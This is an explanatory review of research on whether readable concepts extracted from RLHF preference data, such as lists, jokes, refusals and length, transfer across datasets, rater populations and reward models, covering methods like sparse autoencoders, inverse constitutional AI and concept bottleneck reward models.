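# Do concepts extracted from preference data transfer across reward models and rater populations?

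## Preference data, reward models and what transfer means

To build a chatbot, developers first train a large language model (LLM) to continue text from a very large body of writing. They then adjust it with preference data, which are records of which of two answers a person or another AI system chose. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict these choices and its predictions become the reward in the chatbot's further training. Several research groups have tried to break preference data down into short verbal descriptions of what people preferred, such as "refuses the request" or "uses a list instead of prose". It is an open question whether a description found in one dataset holds for other datasets, other groups of people and other models.

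### How a preference pair comes about

Suppose someone types "My bread came out flat. What did I do wrong?" Response A is a numbered list of four likely causes and their remedies. Response B is two sentences of prose, with a joke about having invented the pancake followed by advice to buy fresh yeast. The person picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the label "A" make one preference pair. A dataset holds thousands of these pairs, and the people who choose the labels are its rater pool.

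*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, collected such pairs. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a model. At each turn they saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was, but the team dropped the comparisons with the weakest marks and counted the rest equally. The bread label would therefore be just "A" whether the rater found the list slightly better or far better.

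Crowdworkers' preference labels are noisy. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The team also didn't expect workers to check facts, and workers often preferred replies with dead web links.

### From choices to a score

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a number. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, connects these numbers to choices:

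P(A preferred to B | p) = σ(r(p, A) − r(p, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here p is the prompt and r is the score. If the bread list scores 2.1 and the pancake joke 1.0, the difference is 1.1 and the formula gives A a 75% chance of winning. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each pair adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gave the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.29 if the rater chose the list and about 1.39 if the rater chose the joke. On the helpfulness part of their data, Bai and colleagues found that the formula's probabilities matched the observed choices very well.

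Only differences in score matter. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note that adding ten points to both responses leaves the formula's output unchanged. A score of 2.1 therefore means nothing by itself. They mainly study what the scores represent when people do not choose as the formula assumes. If most raters prefer the list to the joke, the joke to a long essay, and the essay to the list, no three scores can reproduce the pattern. Training then finds the Bradley–Terry model closest on average to the true choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. So changing which pairs people see can change the fitted scores even if no rater's preferences change.

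Pukdee and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers only comparisons that occur in the data, even when the formula fits perfectly. Bai and colleagues found a failure outside their training data. Their models scored a fluent but subtly wrong answer about how American presidential elections work much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. People had written both replies, while the training data contained only replies from language models, and the team suspected that this explained the failure.

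### Why researchers want readable concepts

A developer cannot tell from the score of 2.1 whether the numbering, the number of causes, the length or the lack of a joke produced it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from an online course, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things a reward model compresses into one number, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface the rater used. A chatbot trained hard to raise that number may pick up any of them.

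A concept is a property of a response, stated in words, that may help explain why a rater chose it. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extracted concepts from seven datasets using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a complicated vector as a few active features. In the dataset from LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, the concept with the largest effect was refusal. At equal length, a response that refused more than its rival was predicted to be 31 percentage points less likely to win. When the team read the pairs in which the concept was strongest, they found chatbots correctly refusing toxic requests while the rival often complied. They reversed the labels on 1,000 such pairs, which an ordinary reward model's scores would not have identified, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy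 on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% without the reversal and 25% for guessing, and it did not clearly do worse on the other parts of the test.

Readable concepts predict raters' choices somewhat less accurately than a reward model does. Researchers often measure prediction by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Movva and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.672 for their concepts and 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices. They also warn that their concepts correlate with choices but may not cause them. For example, if thorough answers to questions about bread tend to come as lists, "uses a list" could predict choices because raters prefer thorough answers.

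### Three factors behind every dataset

Movva and colleagues write the probability of a preference pair as a product:

Pr(p, A, B, y) = Pr(p) · Pr(A, B | p) · Pr(y | A, B, p)

The label y is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. Pr(p) is the prompt distribution, which describes what people ask, including whether anyone asks about bread. Pr(A, B | p) is the response distribution, which describes which two answers appear for a prompt, including whether a joke is ever paired with a list. Pr(y | A, B, p) is the label distribution, which describes how raters choose between the two answers.

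Let z be the amount by which A has more of some concept than B. For "makes a joke" in the bread pair, z = −1, because the joke is in B. A simple way to estimate the effect of the concept is to fit

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + βz)

where α is a constant and β is the concept weight. With α = 0 and β = −0.5, a mild dislike of jokes, the formula gives the list a 62% chance. Movva and colleagues use the same form with one more term for the difference in word count, since raters in many datasets favour longer answers.

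Suppose the chatbots behind a dataset never joke. Then z = 0 in every pair, so βz is zero for any β, and the formula predicts the same labels for raters who love jokes as for raters who hate them. Collecting more labels on these pairs would not help estimate β. A concept is a measurable preference of a dataset only if paired responses differ on it. This depends only on the prompts and responses, so a developer can check it before paying any raters. The concept is an expressed preference if it also predicts which response raters chose. The label distribution governs the choice within any given pair, but the estimated weight summarizes choices across whichever pairs the prompts and responses supplied.

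Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would want a reply that affirms their faith, others a secular one. If the chatbot hardly ever produces the religious reply, the dataset has no comparisons that show who wants it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. If a concept is missing from a dataset's results, that is therefore poor evidence that the raters are indifferent to it.

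### The main datasets

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from seven datasets, which differ in all three factors.

- HH-RLHF is the Anthropic set described above. Crowdworkers, mostly in the United States, supplied the labels, with roughly 20 prolific workers behind about 80% of the data at one stage, and Anthropic's own language models wrote the responses. In one part, workers tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful reply.
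- PRISM comes from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Its raters were 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, who scored up to four replies on a slider. The replies came from 21 different LLMs under instructions to stay within 50 words.
- Community Alignment is the work of Zhang and colleagues. It has 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among four responses from one model, most of them prompted to represent diverse values.
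- LMArena began as Chatbot Arena, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe. Visitors write their own prompts and vote before they learn which two models answered. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a total of over 3 million votes, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) stresses that the voting public is large and keeps changing.
- Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), often just "Reddit", takes its labels from the up- and down-votes of users of that discussion site, according to the catalogue entry by Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2025), *Stanford Human Preferences (SHP)*. People wrote the responses, which are pairs of comments under the same question.
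- PKU-SafeRLHF has human labels on answers from models of the Llama family, Meta's open-weight series. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) keeps the judgment of helpfulness apart from the judgment of harmlessness, and a second version merges them into one preference.
- UltraFeedback has no human raters. *UltraFeedback* (2023) uses AI feedback in their place: OpenAI's GPT-4 graded responses from a range of language models.

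"Preferred" means different things across the datasets in this list. A Reddit label adds up the votes of many people who may never have compared the two comments, and Movva and colleagues kept a Reddit pair only if the winner had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. A weight estimated on UltraFeedback describes how GPT-4 grades responses. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored the pairs in five open datasets with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback, its scores matched the recorded preference in only 70–80% of cases.

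How the responses are generated matters as much as who rates them. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about their values. But Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's paired responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with a topic such as abortion, while Community Alignment's differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. They attribute this to how each project generated its responses.

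### Four things that can transfer or fail

Suppose an analyst studies many pairs like the one about bread and finds that lists raise a response's chance of being preferred and jokes lower it. Applying that finding to a second dataset involves four claims, any of which may be false on its own.

Detection transfers if the detector still gives correct readings. A detector is the procedure that measures how strongly a concept is present, such as an autoencoder feature or a language model prompted to judge it (an LLM judge). A joke detector that in practice responds to exclamation marks and emojis will miss deadpan jokes. If z is wrong in many pairs, the estimated weight will usually shrink towards zero, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the new raters don't mind jokes, even if they dislike them as much as the old raters did.

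Variation transfers if paired responses in the new data differ on the concept. PRISM's limit of 50 words hardly leaves room for a list of four causes with four remedies, so both answers about flat bread would probably be short prose. Even if the list detector were flawless and the raters liked lists, these pairs would provide almost no information for estimating the weight on lists.

A concept's weight transfers if its effect on preferences keeps the same sign and size. If it keeps its sign but falls to a tenth of its size, it has transferred only in part. The sign can also change. If people who visit a forum for amusement saw the original bread pair, many might choose the joke. In that case, the detector would still work and the responses would still differ, but the weight on jokes would have changed sign. Movva and colleagues found a similar reversal, in which flippant jokes helped a response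 on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF.

Prediction transfers if the whole set of concepts still forecasts choices. It can fail even when every concept's weight stays the same. Suppose the new raters are professional bakers who have the same slight liking for lists and slight dislike of jokes as the first raters, but care most about whether the diagnosis is correct. If the analyst's set has no concept for correctness, it will predict their choices little better than guessing. Prediction can also succeed when a weight is wrong. If lists are nearly always longer than prose, an analysis that ignores length may attribute an effect of length to the list format. Its forecasts will stay good as long as lists and length go together, but will go wrong once the data include short lists and long paragraphs.

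### Three changes of setting

Any of the four claims could fail on new prompts and responses, even if the raters stay the same. Detectors may be less accurate on unfamiliar text, and the two responses in a pair may no longer differ on a concept. The concept's weight may also change, since a joke that is welcome in an answer about flat bread would be much less welcome in an answer about a cancer diagnosis.

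When new raters judge the same pairs, detection and variation hold automatically because the text and the detector's readings are unchanged. Any failure must then come from the weights or from something the set of concepts leaves out. Having both rater pools judge the same responses is therefore the cleanest way to compare them.

With a new reward model, a calculated probability replaces the distribution of human labels. The Bradley–Terry equation converts the model's score difference for the bread pair into a probability of choosing A. Researchers can then rewrite response A as prose without changing its advice and measure how much the score changes, an experiment that is harder to run at scale with people. A concept that describes the raters well may still describe a reward model badly, because the model only approximates their choices and may have learned a shortcut of its own.

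Existing datasets seldom isolate one of these changes. Switching from LMArena to PRISM changes the prompts, the models that answer, the length limit, the raters and the way they record a choice. If the weight on lists then drops, an analyst cannot tell from the two sets of labels alone which change caused it.

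## How concepts are extracted, and what ties them to their source

An extraction method has to find candidate concepts, build a detector for each and estimate how the concepts affect choices. The type of detector largely determines what an analyst can reuse in a new setting. Some detectors are sets of fitted numbers that work with only one network, while others are sentences that any capable language model can apply.

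### An autoencoder on response differences

Movva and colleagues' method, What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF), first uses an existing OpenAI model to turn each response into an embedding, a vector of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For the bread pair, subtracting the joke's vector from the list's gives a difference vector d = e(A) − e(B). This vector contains information about how the two responses differ, but its individual numbers have no readable meaning.

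The team then trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference vectors from one dataset. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

z = TopK(W₁d), d̂ = W₂z

The matrix W₁ converts d into 32 feature activations. TopK sets all but the strongest to zero, leaving about four active per pair on average, and W₂ maps these to d̂, a reconstruction of d. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the error ‖d − d̂‖². This error can be small only if the 32 features capture differences that recur across many pairs, such as one reply being a list and the other prose. The full training objective adds the error from using only the first eight features, which encourages a mix of broad and narrow concepts.

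Most SAEs allow only activations of zero or more. In a dataset of reply pairs, an activation of zero on a joke feature could then mean either that neither reply contains jokes or that reply B contains more than reply A. Movva and colleagues found that such SAEs learned two features for the same concept, one for each direction, so they let activations be negative. A single joke feature is then positive if A contains more jokes, negative if B does, and zero if neither contains any.

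The choice of 32 features is partly a matter of judgment. Larger SAEs did not predict choices better, but on Community Alignment an SAE with 128 features gave 72 distinct concepts, compared with 24 for the standard size.

Next, an LLM puts each feature into words. It reads five pairs in which the feature is very active and describes what distinguishes the two responses. It does this five times with different examples, and the team keeps the best description. To compare descriptions, a second LLM reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active and records a = +1 if the description fits A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. The score is

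fidelity = corr(z, a)

The team dropped a feature if this correlation was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset passed. When the team replaced the SAE with principal components, a standard way to summarize vectors, only 4.9 passed. But the filter is lenient. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average fidelity was 0.33, so a description can pass and still miss much of what activates the feature. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading the pairs.

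The raters' labels enter only in the last step. For each feature the team fits the logistic regression given earlier, with the length term added:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where ℓ is the difference in word count. Without the length term, features that mostly track length show up as preferences. The team rescales z so that one unit is one standard deviation, which means that a joke weight of β = −0.5 multiplies A's odds of winning by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, for each standard deviation of extra joking. This matters for transfer because the standard deviation belongs to the dataset. If joking varies twice as much in a second dataset, raters with exactly the same dislike of jokes will produce a weight twice as large.

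The win-rate effect avoids part of this problem. The team refits the regression, replacing positive values of z with 1 and negative values with 0, and dropping pairs where z is zero. It then averages σ(α + β + γℓ) − σ(α + γℓ) over the pairs. The 31-point penalty for refusals on LMArena is a win-rate effect.

### How much these concepts explain at home

The team tested how well the concepts predict choices in their source dataset by fitting one regression on all of that dataset's features. They compared it with a regression on the full embedding differences and with a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The last column below is the concepts' AUC minus 0.5, divided by the reward model's AUC minus 0.5.

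| Dataset | Concepts | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share of above-chance AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The shares average 67%. LMArena's share is high, at 93%, partly because its reward model has the lowest AUC of the five, which leaves less to explain.

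On HH-RLHF, about 70% of the AUC gap between the concepts and the reward model exists before the SAE is applied, since the full embedding differences reach only 0.647. Movva and colleagues suggest that some of the missing information concerns how a response fits its prompt, such as whether it answers the question correctly. When they added terms that combine the prompt's embedding with the response's, the AUC rose to 0.674. They had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, from all the datasets, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The concepts therefore describe preferences in open-ended conversation, and these results give no evidence that they transfer to a dataset of programming questions.

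Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and WIMHF never used these explanations. One rater, for example, said that a list made a cycling route easier to follow, and the pair's most active feature was about lists. Across 5,000 pairs, an LLM judge found that at least one of the four active features matched the rater's explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The difference is good evidence that the features capture reasons people recognize. But the match rate for inactive features suggests that many of the feature descriptions, or the raters' explanations, are broad enough to fit many pairs.

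An analyst can apply the concept "makes a joke" from Reddit to HH-RLHF in two ways. The first is to keep the Reddit SAE and embed the new pairs with the same OpenAI model. This keeps the detector unchanged, but its 32 features summarize how Reddit comments differ from each other, so it might have no feature for chatbot refusals, which matter a great deal on LMArena. The second is to keep only the concept's description and ask an LLM judge which reply jokes more. Movva and colleagues did this when they compared datasets, using GPT-5-mini to label 10,000 pairs from each. The description is easier to apply to new data, but the judge is a new detector, and its labels agree only loosely with the SAE's, according to the fidelity scores.

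Either option requires refitting α, β and γ on the new raters' labels to learn what they prefer. An analyst with several datasets can also fit them together in a hierarchical regression, which pulls each dataset's weight towards a shared average. Keeping the old weights and checking how well they predict the new raters' choices is a stricter test.

### Principles written by a language model

An LLM can also read the pairs directly and propose reasons for the choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles, the constitution, and an LLM uses it to judge responses. They reverse this. Given the judgments, their method looks for the constitution c that solves

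maximize agreement(y, ŷ(c)) subject to |c| ≤ n

Here y stands for the original labels, ŷ(c) for the labels an LLM gives when prompted with c, and n for the largest number of principles allowed. Agreement is the percentage of labels that match. The search has five steps:

1. An LLM sees one pair and its label and proposes several principles that could explain the choice. For the bread pair these might be "select the response with a numbered list" and "select the more serious response".
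2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar embeddings, since many pairs lead to nearly the same principle.
3. The method keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. An LLM applies each remaining principle to the pairs and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant".
5. The method drops principles that do not help to reproduce the labels, or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct minus incorrect answers and keeps the top n.

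The last two steps do most of the work. When Findeis and colleagues left them out, agreement fell on every dataset they tried.

A constitution has no numerical weights, so if one principle favours lists and another favours brevity, the LLM applying them decides how to balance the two. But each principle's wording fixes the direction of the preference. Applying "select the more serious response" to Reddit, where jokes help, would therefore make predictions worse than leaving the principle out. A new rater pool requires repeating at least steps 4 and 5, and a pool with different reasons for its preferences requires new principles.

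Testing whether a constitution works with another LLM is hard because LLMs already share many common human preferences. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs that four people each labelled, an LLM with no constitution agreed with the labels so often that a constitution could add little. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed the labels, so that an LLM could only do well by following the constitution against its own tendencies. In one version, which used 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, agreement with the reversed labels was 61% with a constitution and 34% without one.

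They then gave other models constitutions that GPT-4o had written from a smaller sample. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did no better than chance with them. Anthropic's Claude models did better with the constitution that had worked best on the extraction pairs, but were still somewhat less accurate than GPT-4o. The same wording can therefore give different results with different judges. Findeis and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5-Turbo's result to a limited ability to follow principles that conflict with its usual judgments.

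They ran two further experiments on transfer between people. In the first, they picked two LMArena visitors with different tastes, who had labelled 9 and 12 pairs, and extracted a constitution of three principles for each. Each constitution improved predictions for its own visitor but did not work well for the other. In the second, they used two groups of PRISM participants born in different regions. One group liked Mistral-7b more than other participants did, and the other disliked Llama-2-7b more. The constitution for the first group favoured concise replies, while constitutions for the second often favoured detailed descriptions. Neither group's constitution worked well for the other.

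These results are weak evidence of how often concepts transfer between people, because the researchers chose the visitors and groups for their differences and tested each constitution on the same few pairs that produced it. In the PRISM comparison, the pairs were also selected differently for each group. Mistral-7b won all 30 of the first group's pairs, and Llama-2-7b lost all 80 of the second group's. A principle about conciseness may therefore just describe how Mistral-7b writes, and two groups with identical tastes could have produced different constitutions from these pairs.

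A larger experiment tested principles across datasets. The team generated 400 candidate principles from 500 PRISM pairs and 500 LMArena pairs, selected by hand those that looked like possible biases, and had GPT-4o-mini apply them to about 13,000 pairs. These included pairs from AlpacaEval, which was not used to generate the principles. The table shows the share of relevant pairs in which the principle matched the raters' choice, with the share of all pairs to which it was relevant in brackets.

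| Select the response that... | AlpacaEval | LMArena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| provides a numbered list | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| is overly lengthy | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| is overly general and vague | 30% (16%) | 27% (10%) | 26% (23%) |
| emphasizes neutrality over information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

The preference for numbered lists and the dislike of vagueness carried over to AlpacaEval. Neutrality helped a response on PRISM but hurt it on LMArena, and it was relevant to only about 14 pairs in AlpacaEval, too few to draw a conclusion. These results show that transfer can differ between principles, but they don't give a rate of transfer because the team selected the principles by hand.

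A principle may also fail to transfer because it was never the raters' reason for their choices. Findeis and colleagues stress that several quite different constitutions can reproduce the same labels equally well.

Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, using each method's top ten concepts per dataset. With length and the method's other concepts held constant, 43 of WIMHF's 50 concepts significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. In a regression with both sets together, 34 and 21 were significant, although Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to find broad principles, such as answering directly with specifics, and missed the dislike of refusals in LMArena. Broad principles may well hold in more datasets, partly because they are less informative about each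 one.

### Features inside the reward model

WIMHF and Inverse Constitutional AI need only text and labels. Other researchers apply SAEs to a reward model's activations, the vectors its layers compute to produce a score. This approach dates back to at least July 2024. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites work from that month that used SAEs to interpret preference models, another name for reward models.

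Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM around such an SAE. They first trained the SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model as it processed 50 million passages of general web text. They took the activations at the end of each sentence, because they wanted features that reflect a whole sentence instead of a single word. They then removed the layers above, attached the SAE's encoder and computed the score as a weighted sum of its features:

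r(p, A) = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ(p, A)

Finally, they trained the weights w, together with the layers below the encoder, on 80,000 preference pairs. Since the score is a sum, the difference between two responses' scores is also a sum, with one term for each feature. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives an equation much like WIMHF's regression. But w describes how this reward model calculates a score, and it matches the raters' preferences only as far as the model learned them.

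The readable layer did not reduce accuracy. The larger SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 71.8 of a conventional model from the group that had compiled SARM's training data. The score fell to 68.4 when the team replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, so the SAE helped, but a layer with no readable features still achieved most of the score.

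GPT-4o wrote the descriptions after training, by reading passages that activated each feature. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations". It responds to warnings against requesting sensitive information by email and to an ordinary offer to answer further questions. An analyst who transferred only the label to another reward model would lose the feature's response to the offer, which might account for some of its effect on the score.

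The analyst could not move the feature itself to another reward model. If we shuffled the order of the numbers in a reward model's activations and rearranged all the weights that read or write them to match, the model would give every response the same score as before, but an SAE trained on the old order would give meaningless output. Two separately trained networks have no shared order, and their vectors may differ in length. Even within SARM, the encoder stays fixed while the layers below it change, so a feature may respond to something different after preference training than it did on web text. WIMHF's SAE also depends on one network, but that network is the separate embedding model, so the SAE can encode responses no matter which reward model scores them.

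Closely related networks are a partial exception. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. For the smaller Gemma model and for Llama, these SAEs came from the base model, which had learned only to continue text, while the reward models used the version trained to follow instructions. These reward models were competitive with others, which suggests that a feature can remain usable after moderate further training of the same network. This result is not evidence that a Gemma feature could work in Llama.

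SparseRM leaves the language model unchanged and chooses features by comparing how often they are active in the two kinds of response:

Δⱼ = (share of chosen responses that activate feature j) − (share of rejected responses that activate it)

The method keeps the 128 features with the highest values and the 128 with the lowest. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the method measures how far a response's activations point in each of the 256 directions. A small network turns these measurements into a score. A new rater pool can use the same SAE but needs a new selection of features. If the new raters like jokes and the old ones did not, a joke feature would move from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and the small network would need retraining.

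Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions capture stable preferences. As evidence, they compared SparseRM with a reward model built on the full activations, using each to filter chatbot-generated pairs that differed from the reward models' training data. The chatbot did slightly better after training on the pairs SparseRM had filtered, by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points across three tests. Another result in the same work casts doubt on the role of the concepts. When randomly chosen directions replaced the selected ones, the reward model's accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF was 93.0% instead of 94.4%, and the differences on the other two datasets were 2.2 and 2.9 points. Evidently a reward model can predict choices well from many different sets of measurements, so high accuracy on a new dataset would not show that the named concepts had transferred.

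### Concepts chosen before looking at the data

Instead of discovering concepts, developers can write down a list and train a model to measure them. In a concept bottleneck model, the final output depends on the input only through such a list. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, used ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. Their reward is

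r(p, A) = Σₖ wₖ(p) cₖ(p, A), with k running from 1 to 10

One network computes the concept scores c from the prompt and the response. Another computes the weights w from the prompt alone, so correctness could count for more in the question about flat bread than in a request for a limerick about it. Training uses pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, with labels for which response is better overall and which is better on each concept.

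GPT-4o supplied the concept labels. Labelling ten concepts for every pair is expensive, so the first network also estimates the uncertainty of each concept score. The training procedure then requests the labels expected to reduce uncertainty most.

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, has a similar structure but a different source of labels. According to Zhang, Shi and colleagues, developers build reward models of this type by training several output heads on the activations of an existing reward model. Each head predicts people's or AI systems' absolute ratings of one quality, such as helpfulness or verbosity, and a weighted sum turns the predictions into one score. In ArmoRM, a small network called a gating network sets the weights. Laguna and colleagues object that the ratings cover different qualities in different datasets and that some of the concepts are redundant. If only one dataset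 has ratings for verbosity, the verbosity head learns from that dataset's texts alone.

Fixed concepts are the simplest to carry over. The same network can score the same ten concepts on any new pair, so an analyst can compare weights between datasets without having to match up their concepts. For new raters, the analyst only needs to refit the weights, as long as the concept scores remain accurate on the new text. To study another reward model, the analyst can relate its scores to the ten concept scores without access to its activations.

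But raters may understand a concept differently from the model that scores it. The "honesty" score in Laguna and colleagues' model reproduces GPT-4o's judgments of honesty, and a new group of raters may care about a different kind of honesty. A fixed list of concepts also cannot reveal a preference left off it. In Community Alignment, WIMHF found that emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. None of the ten concepts would have identified sustainability as the cause, although some of its effect might have appeared as poor helpfulness or instruction following.

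## The view that concepts are shared and only their weights change

On this view, raters and reward models judge responses by the same properties, which include clarity, expertise, tone, length and perhaps a few dozen others. A fixed list of concepts would then be enough, because settings would differ mainly in how much each property counts. These differences can be large. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and hurt it on HH-RLHF, but one joke concept with two different weights describes both groups.

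If this view is right, a developer can extract concepts once and then needs only enough labels from each new group to refit the weights. The view can also explain why a concept from one dataset seems absent from another. Its weight may be close to zero there, or the responses in each pair may not differ on it.

This flexibility makes the view hard to refute, because an analyst who finds a new concept could always claim that it was already on the list with a weight of zero. The view is testable only if the list is fairly short and the analyst completes it before looking at the new setting. A fair test would be to extract concepts in some settings, freeze the list, refit the weights in a new setting and compare the result with a fresh extraction there. Existing studies each cover part of this test.

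### A regression with shared and domain-specific weights

*Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) provides the most direct evidence with readable concepts. It uses 800 preference pairs from each of eight domains: 400 to find concepts and 400 to fit and test the weights. Five domains are groups of Reddit forums: general questions, travel, food, legal advice, and "picks" (book and film recommendations). The sixth is software questions from Stack Overflow, and the last two are PKU's safety data and UltraFeedback.

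Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read the pairs in batches of five, often on the same topic or task, and proposed ten concepts per batch that might explain the choices. The 300 batches per domain produced many duplicates, and 624 concepts remained after the team merged them. The team calls 75 of these shared because Gemini found them in at least four domains. It found the other 549 in only one to three domains.

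Gemini also served as the detector. For each prompt, it picked the relevant concepts, then recorded +1 if response A fitted a concept's definition better, −1 if B did and 0 if they were equal. Irrelevant concepts also got 0. In a second version, Gemini scored each response separately from 1 to 7 and the team subtracted one score from the other. Six people checked a sample of the comparisons. They agreed with each other only modestly (average Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 perfect agreement), and Gemini's agreement with their majority was slightly higher, at 0.33.

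The regression resembles the one Movva and colleagues used, but the weights for domain d have two parts:

β(d) = b + s(d)

Here b contains the weights common to all domains, and s(d) contains the adjustments for domain d. If "well structured" has a shared weight of 0.2 and an adjustment of 0.3 for food, being better structured adds 0.5 to the bread list's side of the comparison. In a domain the model has never seen, it would add only 0.2. A concept outside the shared 75 always has a weight of zero in b.

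Calderon and colleagues choose b and all the s(d) together by solving

minimize Σ_d [ L_d(b + s(d)) + α L_d(b) ] + λ_b‖b‖₁ + λ_s Σ_d ‖s(d)‖₁

L_d(w) is the total prediction penalty on domain d's pairs with weights w, calculated as in reward model training. The term L_d(b + s(d)) penalizes poor predictions from the full weights, and αL_d(b), which the team added, penalizes poor predictions from the shared weights alone. Without this second term, the adjustments could correct b's errors in every training domain, leaving b to predict poorly in a new domain where no adjustment is available. The team set α to 1/8, one divided by the number of domains.

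The last two terms penalize the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. They also influence what counts as shared. Suppose humour has a full weight of 0.3 in seven domains and −0.2 in the eighth, and λ_b is twice λ_s, as in some of the team's runs. Setting the shared weight b to 0.3 requires a single adjustment of −0.5, so the total penalty is 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1 in units of λ_s. Setting b to 0 requires an adjustment in every domain, and the total penalty is 7 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.3. Both choices give the same full weights, but the penalty is smaller with one shared weight and one exception.

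### How much survives in a new domain

For the in-domain test, the team trained on pairs from all eight domains and predicted other pairs from the same domains. For the out-of-domain test, they trained on seven domains and predicted the eighth with b alone. Accuracy on human preferences was 65.5% in domain and 62.9% out of domain. (The "human" labels include UltraFeedback's, which come from GPT-4.)

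Raw accuracy makes the transfer look almost complete, since 62.9 is 96% of 65.5. But a coin toss gets 50% right, which is already 76% of 65.5, so this ratio would look respectable even for weights that predicted nothing. The retained share subtracts chance from both figures:

(62.9 − 50) / (65.5 − 50) = 12.9 / 15.5 ≈ 83%

By this measure, the shared weights lose about a sixth of what the concepts could predict with training data from the domain itself.

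Calderon and colleagues repeated the procedure with choices made by two reward models and nine LLM judges, some of which were the same model with different prompts. Averaged over all twelve sources of labels, accuracy was 78.4% in domain and 77.2% out of domain, which is a retained share of about 96%. One possible reason accuracy fell more for human labels is that GPT-4o is the same judge in every domain, whereas the people who vote on travel questions may not be the people who vote on software. Another is that the topic might change one person's priorities more than a language model's.

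Simpler regressions give the view further support. One with only shared weights predicted human choices with 62.3% accuracy whether or not its training data included the tested domain. Another with separate weights for each domain reached 63.6%, compared with 65.5% for the combined model, so pairs from other domains evidently helped. Removing the added loss term barely changed average accuracy over the twelve sources in domain, at 78.3%, but lowered it to 75.9% out of domain.

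Adding the adjustments to the shared weights raised in-domain accuracy on human choices by 3.2 points, about a fifth of the combined model's advantage over chance.

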